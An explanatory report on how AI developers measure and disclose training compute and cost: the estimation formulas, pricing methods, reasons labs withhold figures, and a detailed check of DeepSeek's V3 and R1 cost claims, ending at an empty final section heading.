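# How reliable are AI developers' published training costs and compute figures?

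## What do training cost and training compute measure?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs text through the model, measures how far the model's predictions are from the actual text, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of words, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

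Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training cost is the money spent on training it. Investors and rival developers follow both numbers, and legislators have begun to write them into law. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Whoever calculates either number has to decide what to count and, for cost, what prices to use.

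### Units and stages

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It runs about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, so a developer who can train in that format can do the same number of operations in roughly half the chip time.

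Chip time is measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) in use for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day make 24,000 GPU-hours. The figure means little without the name of the chip, since newer chips do more work and cost more per hour.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. *Estimation*, the method notes for the AI model database of the research institute Epoch AI, says it is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20 to 60 per cent. No run reaches 100 per cent because chips are idle part of the time, waiting for data to arrive from memory and from other chips or for an earlier step of the calculation to finish.

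Training also has stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from very large collections of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, partly through further examples and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises bad ones. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since used post-training much more, so a figure for pretraining alone can leave out more than it once did.

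### Two ways to count the operations

One formula starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. Active parameters are the parameters a model uses to process each token. Older "dense" models use all of their parameters every time, while many newer models use only some. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the text, takes one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, sets out this derivation. Jared Kaplan and colleagues used the same rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), leaving out a term that grows with the length of the passages the model reads.

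That omission usually makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model with published technical details, Erben and colleagues calculated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count, a gap of about 6 per cent.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

This method doesn't require knowledge of the model's design, which developers guard closely. It does require the utilisation, which developers can measure but outsiders usually have to assume.

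The formulas use different facts, so each can be used to check the other. Erben and colleagues compared the two results for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate both, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Even a careful compute figure can therefore be off by tens of per cent, apart from any disagreement about what it should include.

### One run, several prices

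Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, and the hardware formula gives

1,000 × 2,592,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training a model with 20 billion active parameters on 8.6 trillion tokens would require about 1.03 × 10^24 floating-point operations (6 × 20 billion × 8.6 trillion) and take 720,000 GPU-hours.

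The simplest way to turn this into money is to multiply GPU-hours by a market price for renting the chips, which gives the rental-price cost. The result depends on which price is used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Rates also differ for customers who commit for a year. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a firm of chip-industry analysts. Across these prices, our imaginary run costs anywhere from $1.2 million to $2.5 million for the same computation.

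A developer that owns its chips pays no rent. Its amortised cost is the share of the hardware's purchase price that it assigns to the run, plus energy. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, worked out a standard way to calculate it, and the steps are easy to follow with the same run:

1. Take the price of a chip. An H100 card sold for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026 according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a page from a company that rents out chips; say $30,000.
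2. Add the server around it and the network between servers. Cottier and colleagues multiply by 1.64 and then by 1.23, which gives about $60,500 per chip, or $60.5 million for the thousand.
3. Allow for age. They assume that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as better chips appear. If the developer bought the chips a year before the run, $43.8 million of value remains.
4. Charge the run with the value lost while it lasts. Over 30 days that is about 2.65 per cent, or $1.16 million.
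5. Add energy. With servers and cooling, a thousand H100s at full power use about a million kilowatt-hours in 30 days, some $100,000 at an assumed 10 cents each.

The total is about $1.3 million. With brand-new chips it would be $1.7 million.

| How the developer prices the 30-day run | Cost |
|---|---|
| Amortised, chips one year old | $1.3 million |
| Amortised, new chips | $1.7 million |
| Rental, one-year contract, October 2025 ($1.70 an hour) | $1.2 million |
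| Rental, one-year contract, March 2026 ($2.35) | $1.7 million |
| Rental, transaction index, October 2026 ($2.74) | $2.0 million |
| Rental, median advertised rate, October 2026 ($3.53) | $2.5 million |
| Buying the hardware outright | $60.5 million |

For the real models that Cottier and colleagues studied, costs based on rental prices were on average about twice those based on amortisation. They prefer amortisation for the largest models because the developers of those models mostly own their chips or have private deals below the public rate. But their amortisation formula also relies on an assumption, that chips lose value steadily. In the winter of 2025–26, the H100's contract price instead rose by almost 40 per cent. A developer that could have rented out its chips at the higher rate gave up more by training on them than the formula includes.

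### Where the count stops

All the prices in the table except the last concern one successful run. The phrase "what the model cost" can take in a good deal more. There are five common places to draw the line, each enclosing the one before:

1. The final training run: the training that produced the released model, without the experiments and failed attempts before it. A developer may count only the pretraining part.
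2. All training stages, which brings in post-training.
3. Development compute: the computation spent on experiments, smaller test models, failed runs and data generation.
4. Staff and data: the pay of researchers and engineers, including shares in the company, and the cost of buying, licensing or labelling training material.
5. The whole hardware fleet: the purchase price of all the developer's chips and servers, including those that serve customers, and of the buildings that house them.

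These measures differ widely for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Cottier and colleagues estimated that its final run cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy. When they included experiments and other computation during development, the amortised hardware alone came to $90 million. Staff costs came on top of that, and made up between 29 and 49 per cent of the total development cost for the four models they examined in this way. Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, twenty times the estimate for the final run. All of these are outside estimates with wide margins, and they leave out the cost of the data and most of the data centre. Cottier and colleagues had evidence from only a handful of projects on how much compute development uses beyond the final run, so they assumed that the total was anywhere from 1.2 to 4 times the final run's compute.

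Two people can therefore give figures for the same model that differ twentyfold and both be correct, because they are measuring different things. The amortised cost of the final run is roughly what a competitor that already has a data centre would pay to repeat the training if it knew exactly what to do. A newcomer would want to know the price of the hardware and of all the experiments that showed the first developer which run to attempt. Comparing the cost of one developer's final run with another's annual budget does not show that the first developer is many times more efficient.

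Compute figures also depend on what is counted. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should add up compute for the AI Act. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best 10, it should count the computation behind all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. Developers can leave out exploratory research and failed experiments whose results they throw away. They can also leave out the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs are used to train a "student" model, a technique called distillation.

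Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a much broader count. They want developers to include everything they spend on the way to the final system, with exceptions for free public resources and for work done only to reduce risks to society, because people game narrow definitions. For example, a developer could train an expensive teacher model, distil it into a cheap student model and report only the student. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million, as a case where the teacher's training was not counted. Erben and colleagues would leave out abandoned experiments, which they think advance the field in general more than they improve any particular model. The narrower count is reasonable as a rough guide to what a finished model can do, but it is plainly too small for judging what it took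 to develop that model.

### Four grades of evidence

A published figure can be wrong even if the developer clearly defines what it covers. How far readers can rely on it depends on how well the developer supports it, so it helps to sort published figures into four grades on that basis.

The weakest is a bare claim, a number given without supporting detail. The person making it may know the true figure very well, but no one else can recalculate it. In 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said that leading developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues interpreted this as an amortised cost.

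A cost or compute claim is better when the developer also publishes its inputs: the type and number of chips, the hours, the assumed price, the active parameters and the tokens. Readers can then redo the arithmetic and check whether the two compute formulas agree. Developers often supply only some of the inputs. The developer of iGPT-L, a 2020 image model, stated that training had taken roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI had to assume the number format and a utilisation of 30 per cent to convert that into 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Redoing the arithmetic exposes mistakes and impossible combinations of inputs, but it will not reveal whether a developer has invented a consistent set of inputs or left out a month of training.

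The next kind of claim has been reviewed by referees, independent specialists who read a paper before a journal publishes it. They can demand missing inputs, question assumptions and require the developer to state what the figure covers. They normally work from the manuscript and the developer's answers, without access to the developer's computers or accounts.

The strongest grade is for a claim that someone outside the company has audited against records. Erben and colleagues list what a check on the hardware side would need, most importantly logs of chip use for the entire training period. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that an auditor could check activity by activity, much as in financial accounting. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company also has records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total use sets an upper limit on the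 size of any single run on that cloud, even when the provider doesn't know what the customer was computing. Until someone checks a figure against such records, it remains self-reported, even if it has been peer-reviewed. An audit also covers only what the auditor was asked to check, so confirming all 720,000 GPU-hours of a final run gives no information about the failed runs before it.

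## Why do the leading laboratories rarely publish these figures?

OpenAI once published the numbers that readers need for such checks. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, the company gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), the amount of training text (300 billion tokens) and the training compute (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP). Multiplying 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion gives almost exactly the published compute figure.

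Three years later, OpenAI stopped publishing these figures. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report includes graphs of performance against training compute, but they show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI also promised to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

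Researchers soon tried to estimate GPT-4's training figures from OpenAI's graphs. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combines the graphs with scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. One calculation implied that GPT-4 had needed about 28 trillion training tokens, although the largest reported dataset held 1.4 trillion. Assuming that GPT-4 used only some of its parameters for each token reduced the estimate to about 2 trillion. The graphs therefore revealed little about GPT-4's training, because a single assumption about the model's design changed the result fourteenfold.

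### What companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies on whether they publish 100 kinds of information. Nine of these concern compute: the computation used in the final training run, the total including experiments, the length of the run, the hardware, who provided it, the energy used, the carbon emitted, the water used, and how the company divides its compute among teams. A separate item covers what the model cost.

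*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that training compute was among the topics they disclosed least about. The average score across all topics fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI (the developer of the Grok models) and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

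Part of the fall may come from changes to the Index, since the 2025 edition has many new questions and several new companies. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training its model had taken 6 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2025 it disclosed no compute figure, even though it had the third-highest score in the Index. Meta, which had been open about the technical details of Llama 3.1, released no technical report for its successor, Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the company about it.

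### What a rival could learn from one number

Competition is the best-documented reason that the leading laboratories rarely publish their training costs and compute figures. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything that is relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

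METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including on training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

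The redactions are direct evidence that Anthropic worries about helping its rivals, but weaker evidence that this worry extends to compute totals. Bot Mutiny reports that METR said it could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computation), or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free, however, to say it was confident that the recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

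A published compute figure could help a competitor estimate a model's size and running cost. Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens, so the total gives the product of parameters and tokens, and any experienced developer has a fair idea of a sensible ratio between them. If a company reports 10^26 FLOP, the model has about 530 billion active parameters at 60 tokens per parameter, or about 370 billion at 120. The number of active parameters largely determines how much it costs to run the model for customers, so a rival could compare that cost with the public price to estimate the profit margin.

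People do make such inferences. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The next day, in the comments under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier set of guesses about Anthropic's Opus 4 models:

| Nesov's guess | Before the statement | After it |
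|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilisation when running the model for customers | 60–70% | about 40% |

The first two rows multiply to 3 × 10^26 FLOP before and about 7 × 10^25 after, just under the limit Anthropic had named. These are all guesses, and other combinations would fit equally well. A competing laboratory could narrow them down much further because it has records of its own comparable models.

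Anyone can test a released model's performance, so a published compute figure would also let rivals judge how efficient the developer is. If the model performs as well as a rival's own but took a third of the compute, the rival's researchers would know that a better method exists and is worth looking for. From figures for several successive models, rivals could estimate how fast the developer is scaling up and roughly when to expect a much larger model.

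The pattern of disclosure fits this explanation. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses about five times as many points for disclosing the resources behind their models as it gave the other nine. Most of these four, which include IBM and Writer, are not competing to build the most capable model and have less to lose by disclosing these figures. But four companies are a small sample, and they may disclose more because business customers ask for more documentation.

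Secrecy probably keeps the figures from the public more effectively than from competitors, because staff move between laboratories and numbers leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A competitor with good contacts may know whether to believe such a leak, while other readers have little evidence by which to judge it.

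### Is it dangerous to publish compute?

OpenAI did not explain in 2023 how details of GPT-4's training could endanger anyone. Publishing the training methods could plausibly be dangerous, because someone could use them to build a similar model without safeguards. But it is hard to see how a malicious person would use the total number of operations in the training run.

A less direct argument for withholding the figures is that disclosure could help every developer move faster, leaving society less time to prepare for more capable systems. Anthropic's explanation of its redactions fits this concern and the commercial one equally well, because information that speeds up other developers also reduces Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't tell how much each concern influenced the decision. In its October post, though, Anthropic gave compute as an example of commercially sensitive information, not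 of information that malicious actors could use.

### Contracts, investors and the law

In the statements above, no company cites cloud suppliers, investors or legal thresholds as a reason for secrecy. Outsiders can only infer these motives, some more plausibly than others.

Cloud companies negotiate discounts in private. If a developer published both the GPU-hours and the rental cost of a run, every other customer could work out the hourly rate it paid, so the cloud company has good reason to forbid that by contract. But a figure in FLOP doesn't reveal a price, so confidential contracts would explain missing cost figures much better than missing compute figures.

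Concern about investors is a less convincing explanation. Large investors can ask for the numbers under a confidentiality agreement, so not publishing them hides little from those investors. A company that has raised billions might still prefer not to announce that its latest model's final training run cost a small fraction of that, because many readers would ask where the rest went.

Legal thresholds might also discourage disclosure, because publishing a figure above the threshold publicly confirms that the law applies. But they cannot have started the practice, since OpenAI withheld GPT-4's compute in March 2023 and the EU did not adopt its AI Act until 2024. Anthropic's recent behaviour is also evidence against this explanation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had been recommending since June that lawmakers lower a 10^26 threshold to 10^25, according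 to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Other companies may see their interests differently.

### Reasons to shade a figure

A developer that does publish a figure can usually make it look larger or smaller, without stating anything false, by choosing what to count.

A low figure makes the developer look efficient, which helps it attract customers and talented staff. It may also keep a model below a legal threshold. Chinese developers may have another reason to report low figures, because the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. If a Chinese company reports that it trained a strong model with little computation, opponents of the restrictions can argue that they don't work. A company that had used restricted chips would also want to leave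 them out of its report. These incentives do not show that any particular developer misreported its figures.

Publishing a high figure can impress investors and lead smaller rivals to think they cannot afford to compete. But a high figure looks wasteful if the model is ordinary, and it may also bring the model under more regulation. In 2025, as Transformer reports, some observers suggested that xAI had completed a training run of 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates were nearer 10^26. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the company had tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

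Shading is hard to prove because only someone who has seen both the public and private versions of a number can compare them. METR saw both versions of an Anthropic figure, though for a measure other than compute. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

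Anthropic's private report also called the central estimate more likely too high than too low. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company's own analysis supported. The difference mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. A developer that states only that a model used "less than 10^26 FLOP" can likewise be accurate while leaving the actual figure unclear, since it could be just under that limit or a tenth of it.

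### The case for openness

Outsiders can learn a lot from a small disclosure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining loss over several years in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) showed, based on 13 OpenAI models, that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025, an important finding for anyone trying to judge how fast AI is advancing.

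Loss alone doesn't show why the pace changed, because a developer can reduce loss with larger training runs or better methods. The cause matters for policy because governments can slow or monitor progress by watching chips and data centres if it comes from larger runs, but less effectively if it comes from better methods. METR could rule out faster compute growth at Anthropic because it had seen the compute data. If developers published compute alongside loss, anyone could make the same check for each developer.

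The main reason given is that disclosure helps competitors, and those who have disclosed figures accept this. Pachocki wrote that the loss data gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs the concern. McCandlish likewise conceded that Anthropic's compute statement put it at a competitive disadvantage. The disadvantage is smaller if rivals also disclose. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* twelve days after Pachocki's article and described this as "responding in kind", so neither company's position was public for long without the other's.

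Another reply is that developers can show the data to trusted evaluators and let them publish conclusions. OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement in the GPT-4 report, and Anthropic now gives METR access much like an employee's. This protects trade secrets and allows a far more thorough examination than any published figure would. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, accepts the redactions in the assessment because he thinks there would be no assessment without them. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he also wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

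Even when outside evaluators are involved, the developer keeps a great deal of control. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute and a plan for outside evaluators to monitor such measures. But Bot Mutiny reports that during METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split compute between safety and improving capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

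Developers could compromise by publishing rounded figures. For the size of the training data, the 2024 Transparency Index required only one significant figure, such as "4 trillion tokens". GPT-4 still scored zero on this item, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, the Index's score sheet for the model. A rounded compute figure would be enough for most public purposes, including deciding where to set a legal threshold. Publishing it would still put a developer at some competitive disadvantage, since even an upper limit let Nesov revise five guesses.

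Outside pressure has increased disclosure before, at least temporarily. When the Index's researchers asked companies to submit their own reports in 2024, several revealed their training compute for the first time, though AI21 Labs' figure was no longer available a year later. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the least-disclosed topics, and they suggest that governments consider whether to require it.

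## What did DeepSeek disclose, and do its numbers add up?

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023, is in the same low-scoring group in the Transparency Index as the leading American laboratories. However, it has published the chip type, the GPU-hours and the assumed price per GPU-hour for two of its models, so anyone can redo its arithmetic. The American laboratories usually withhold this information.

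### The bills for V3 and R1

The first figures came in December 2024, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. V3 is a general-purpose language model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The company reported 2.788 million GPU-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a training cost of $5.576 million.

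In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training, further, mainly with reinforcement learning. The R1 preprint gave no compute or cost figures. Within days, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) noted the omission in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article for SemiAnalysis. They thought it was deliberate, arguing that a figure would have revealed more chips than DeepSeek's public image suggested.

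DeepSeek gave the cost in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the paper. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) contains one paragraph and a small table on the subject. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner that learned by reinforcement learning alone. It used the same number of chips for roughly 80 hours to train R1 itself, and another 5,000 GPU-hours to create training examples. The sum is easy to rebuild:

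(512 × 198) + (512 × 80) + 5,000 = 147,336 GPU-hours

At $2 an hour that comes to about $294,700. DeepSeek rounds the hours to 147,000 first and so arrives at $294,000.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
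| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Both totals are based on rental prices. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, according to Patel and colleagues, so the $2 rate is a convention and doesn't show what the company paid. The total depends heavily on the rate used. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, close to DeepSeek's own number, but a cost of $2.9 million, or less than $1.20 an hour.

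DeepSeek describes R1's training as taking "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four full days are 96 hours. Using the longer time would add only about $16,000 to R1's training cost.

V3's pretraining total also agrees with the other numbers in the report. DeepSeek states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and 14.8 trillion tokens at that rate take exactly 2.664 million. On 2,048 chips this is 54 days of work, which fits the company's "less than two months". Measurements rarely match so exactly, so DeepSeek probably calculated the total by multiplying a rounded rate by the number of tokens. If so, the agreement is not evidence that the total is right. A total calculated this way could also leave out time the chips spent idle or restarting after a fault, although DeepSeek reported a smooth run in which it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

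### Does V3's bill fit its design?

A more useful test compares the GPU-hours with the amount of arithmetic that a model of V3's size needs. It uses both of the compute formulas from the beginning of this report:

1. From the model: 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. From the hardware: 2.664 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip.
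4. The H800 has the same computing power as the H100, as Patel and colleagues point out, so its 16-bit peak is just under 10^15 FLOP per second. The implied utilisation is about 35 per cent.

That is ordinary for a large run, where 30 to 50 per cent is typical. The first step slightly understates the computation because it leaves out the calculations that grow with text length and a small extra module that DeepSeek trained to predict further ahead.

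DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy calculation with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is about twice the one used to calculate the 35 per cent. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation is only about 17 per cent. The fairest figure lies somewhere between the two, because DeepSeek kept more precise numbers for the parts of the model that are sensitive to rounding, such as attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it.

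On the 8-bit reading, DeepSeek's chips ran well below the usual rate, because V3 sends each token to a few of its many "expert" sub-networks, which sit on different machines, and the H800's connections are slow. DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as computation, so its engineers wrote software to run the two at the same time. They didn't need exceptional utilisation to finish in the hours they reported, which makes that figure easier to believe.

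Other developers' figures also suggest that V3's are plausible. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments considering their own models, lists the size, tokens and GPU-hours of several open models trained on chips of the same generation as V3's. Dividing estimated training compute by chip time, as for V3, gives about 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip for Apertus-70B and 2.4 × 10^14 for Olmo 3.1, compared with 3.4 × 10^14 for V3. Olmo's hours may include work after pretraining, which would lower its result. V3's rate is somewhat higher than both, as expected given that DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic and put a lot of effort into efficiency.

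The figures are consistent with each other and with what other teams achieved on similar hardware. This is decent evidence against the suspicion that V3's final run cost many times more than DeepSeek reported. If a model of this size had needed ten times the GPU-hours for the same tokens, utilisation would have been 3.5 per cent, which would be very poor for such skilled engineers.

But the test is easy to pass. Erben and colleagues give a wider range for utilisation, 20 to 60 per cent, and with that range any pretraining total from about 1.5 to 4.6 million GPU-hours would have passed. If the true total was 3.7 million and DeepSeek left out a million, the published numbers would look the same as they do now.

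Outsiders also can't check all the inputs. Anyone can download V3's parameters, so the model's size can be confirmed, but outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens and hours. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper on V3's hardware, repeats the figure of 2,048 chips, but DeepSeek's own staff wrote that paper too. Outsiders would need chip logs or accounts to verify the hours.

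### Does R1's bill fit?

R1's reported training cost is harder to check because chip utilisation during reinforcement learning is low and varies a lot. The model must generate many answers to each question, one token at a time, which leaves chips idle while they load data from memory.

A rough calculation is still possible. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives 10,400 training steps for R1-Zero with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. For each token, generation takes about 2 operations per active parameter, a comparison with a frozen copy of the model takes 2 more, and learning takes 6. DeepSeek describes answers of "hundreds to thousands of tokens", so 10,000 is a generous average to assume:

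5.3 million × 10,000 × 10 × 37 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP

In 198 hours at their 16-bit peak, 512 chips could do about 18 times the computation the run needed. The run therefore fits comfortably into the reported time, but it would also fit into half that time, so this check can catch only a large error.

A comparison with MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is more informative. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, MiniMax reported that reinforcement learning for its M1 model, which has 46 billion active parameters, took about three weeks on 512 H800s. That comes to about 258,000 GPU-hours and $0.53 million. R1-Zero took about 40 per cent as many GPU-hours. MiniMax's figure is also self-reported, but two separate companies have now given totals of the same order of magnitude for similar work.

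If the R1 figures are right, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis were wrong about why the preprint left them out. A run on 512 chips could not have revealed a hidden stockpile, since DeepSeek had already disclosed a cluster four times as large. They also expected creating training examples to take "a significant amount of compute", but DeepSeek's table lists only 5,000 GPU-hours for it. Either reinforcement learning took less compute than they thought or the table covers only part of the work.

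### What DeepSeek left out

Directly after giving the total for V3, DeepSeek wrote that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a version of the model with one component removed or changed, to find out how much that component contributes.

The report contains enough detail to estimate the compute used in one such experiment. Before relying on 8-bit arithmetic for V3, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens and comparing the results with 16-bit versions. The larger model was similar in size to V3's predecessor, V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. Training it in both formats would take about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8 per cent of V3's pretraining compute. This experiment tested only the number format,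 and V3 also depended on new ideas about attention, the expert sub-networks and the training schedule. Patel and colleagues write that the attention method alone took several months to develop.

V3's post-training figure looks especially narrow. DeepSeek lists 5,000 GPU-hours, which its cluster could complete in about two and a half hours. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the post-training of an open model with 32 billion parameters. For one part of that stage, the developers ran four versions side by side to find the best setting, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That comes to almost 37,000 GPU-hours, about seven times DeepSeek's figure for the whole stage. The two models used different data, so the comparison is loose, but DeepSeek may well have counted only the final successful run. The Olmo developers think a single dollar figure gives a poor picture of the resources a model needs, and they published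 the calendar time of each stage instead.

V3's published cost also excludes the training of its teacher, an early R1-type model. R1 was built on V3-Base, and its published cost excludes the training of that base model.

In the section on R1's cost, DeepSeek doesn't state what the figures exclude. It mentions preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips but gives no hours for them. The *Nature* supplement also covers unsuccessful attempts and several smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The cost table has no line for any of these, or for the separate models that scored R1's answers during training.

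By far the largest cost missing from the $294,000 is that of V3-Base, which anyone building R1 from scratch would have to pretrain first. The two costs total $5.87 million, of which R1's share is 5 per cent.

Neither cost figure includes salaries, data or the purchase of chips. At the $60,500 per chip worked out earlier for an H100 with its server and network, a cluster of 2,048 would cost about $124 million, or 22 times the headline figure for V3. That estimate covers only the machines DeepSeek described.

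### How much has DeepSeek spent in total?

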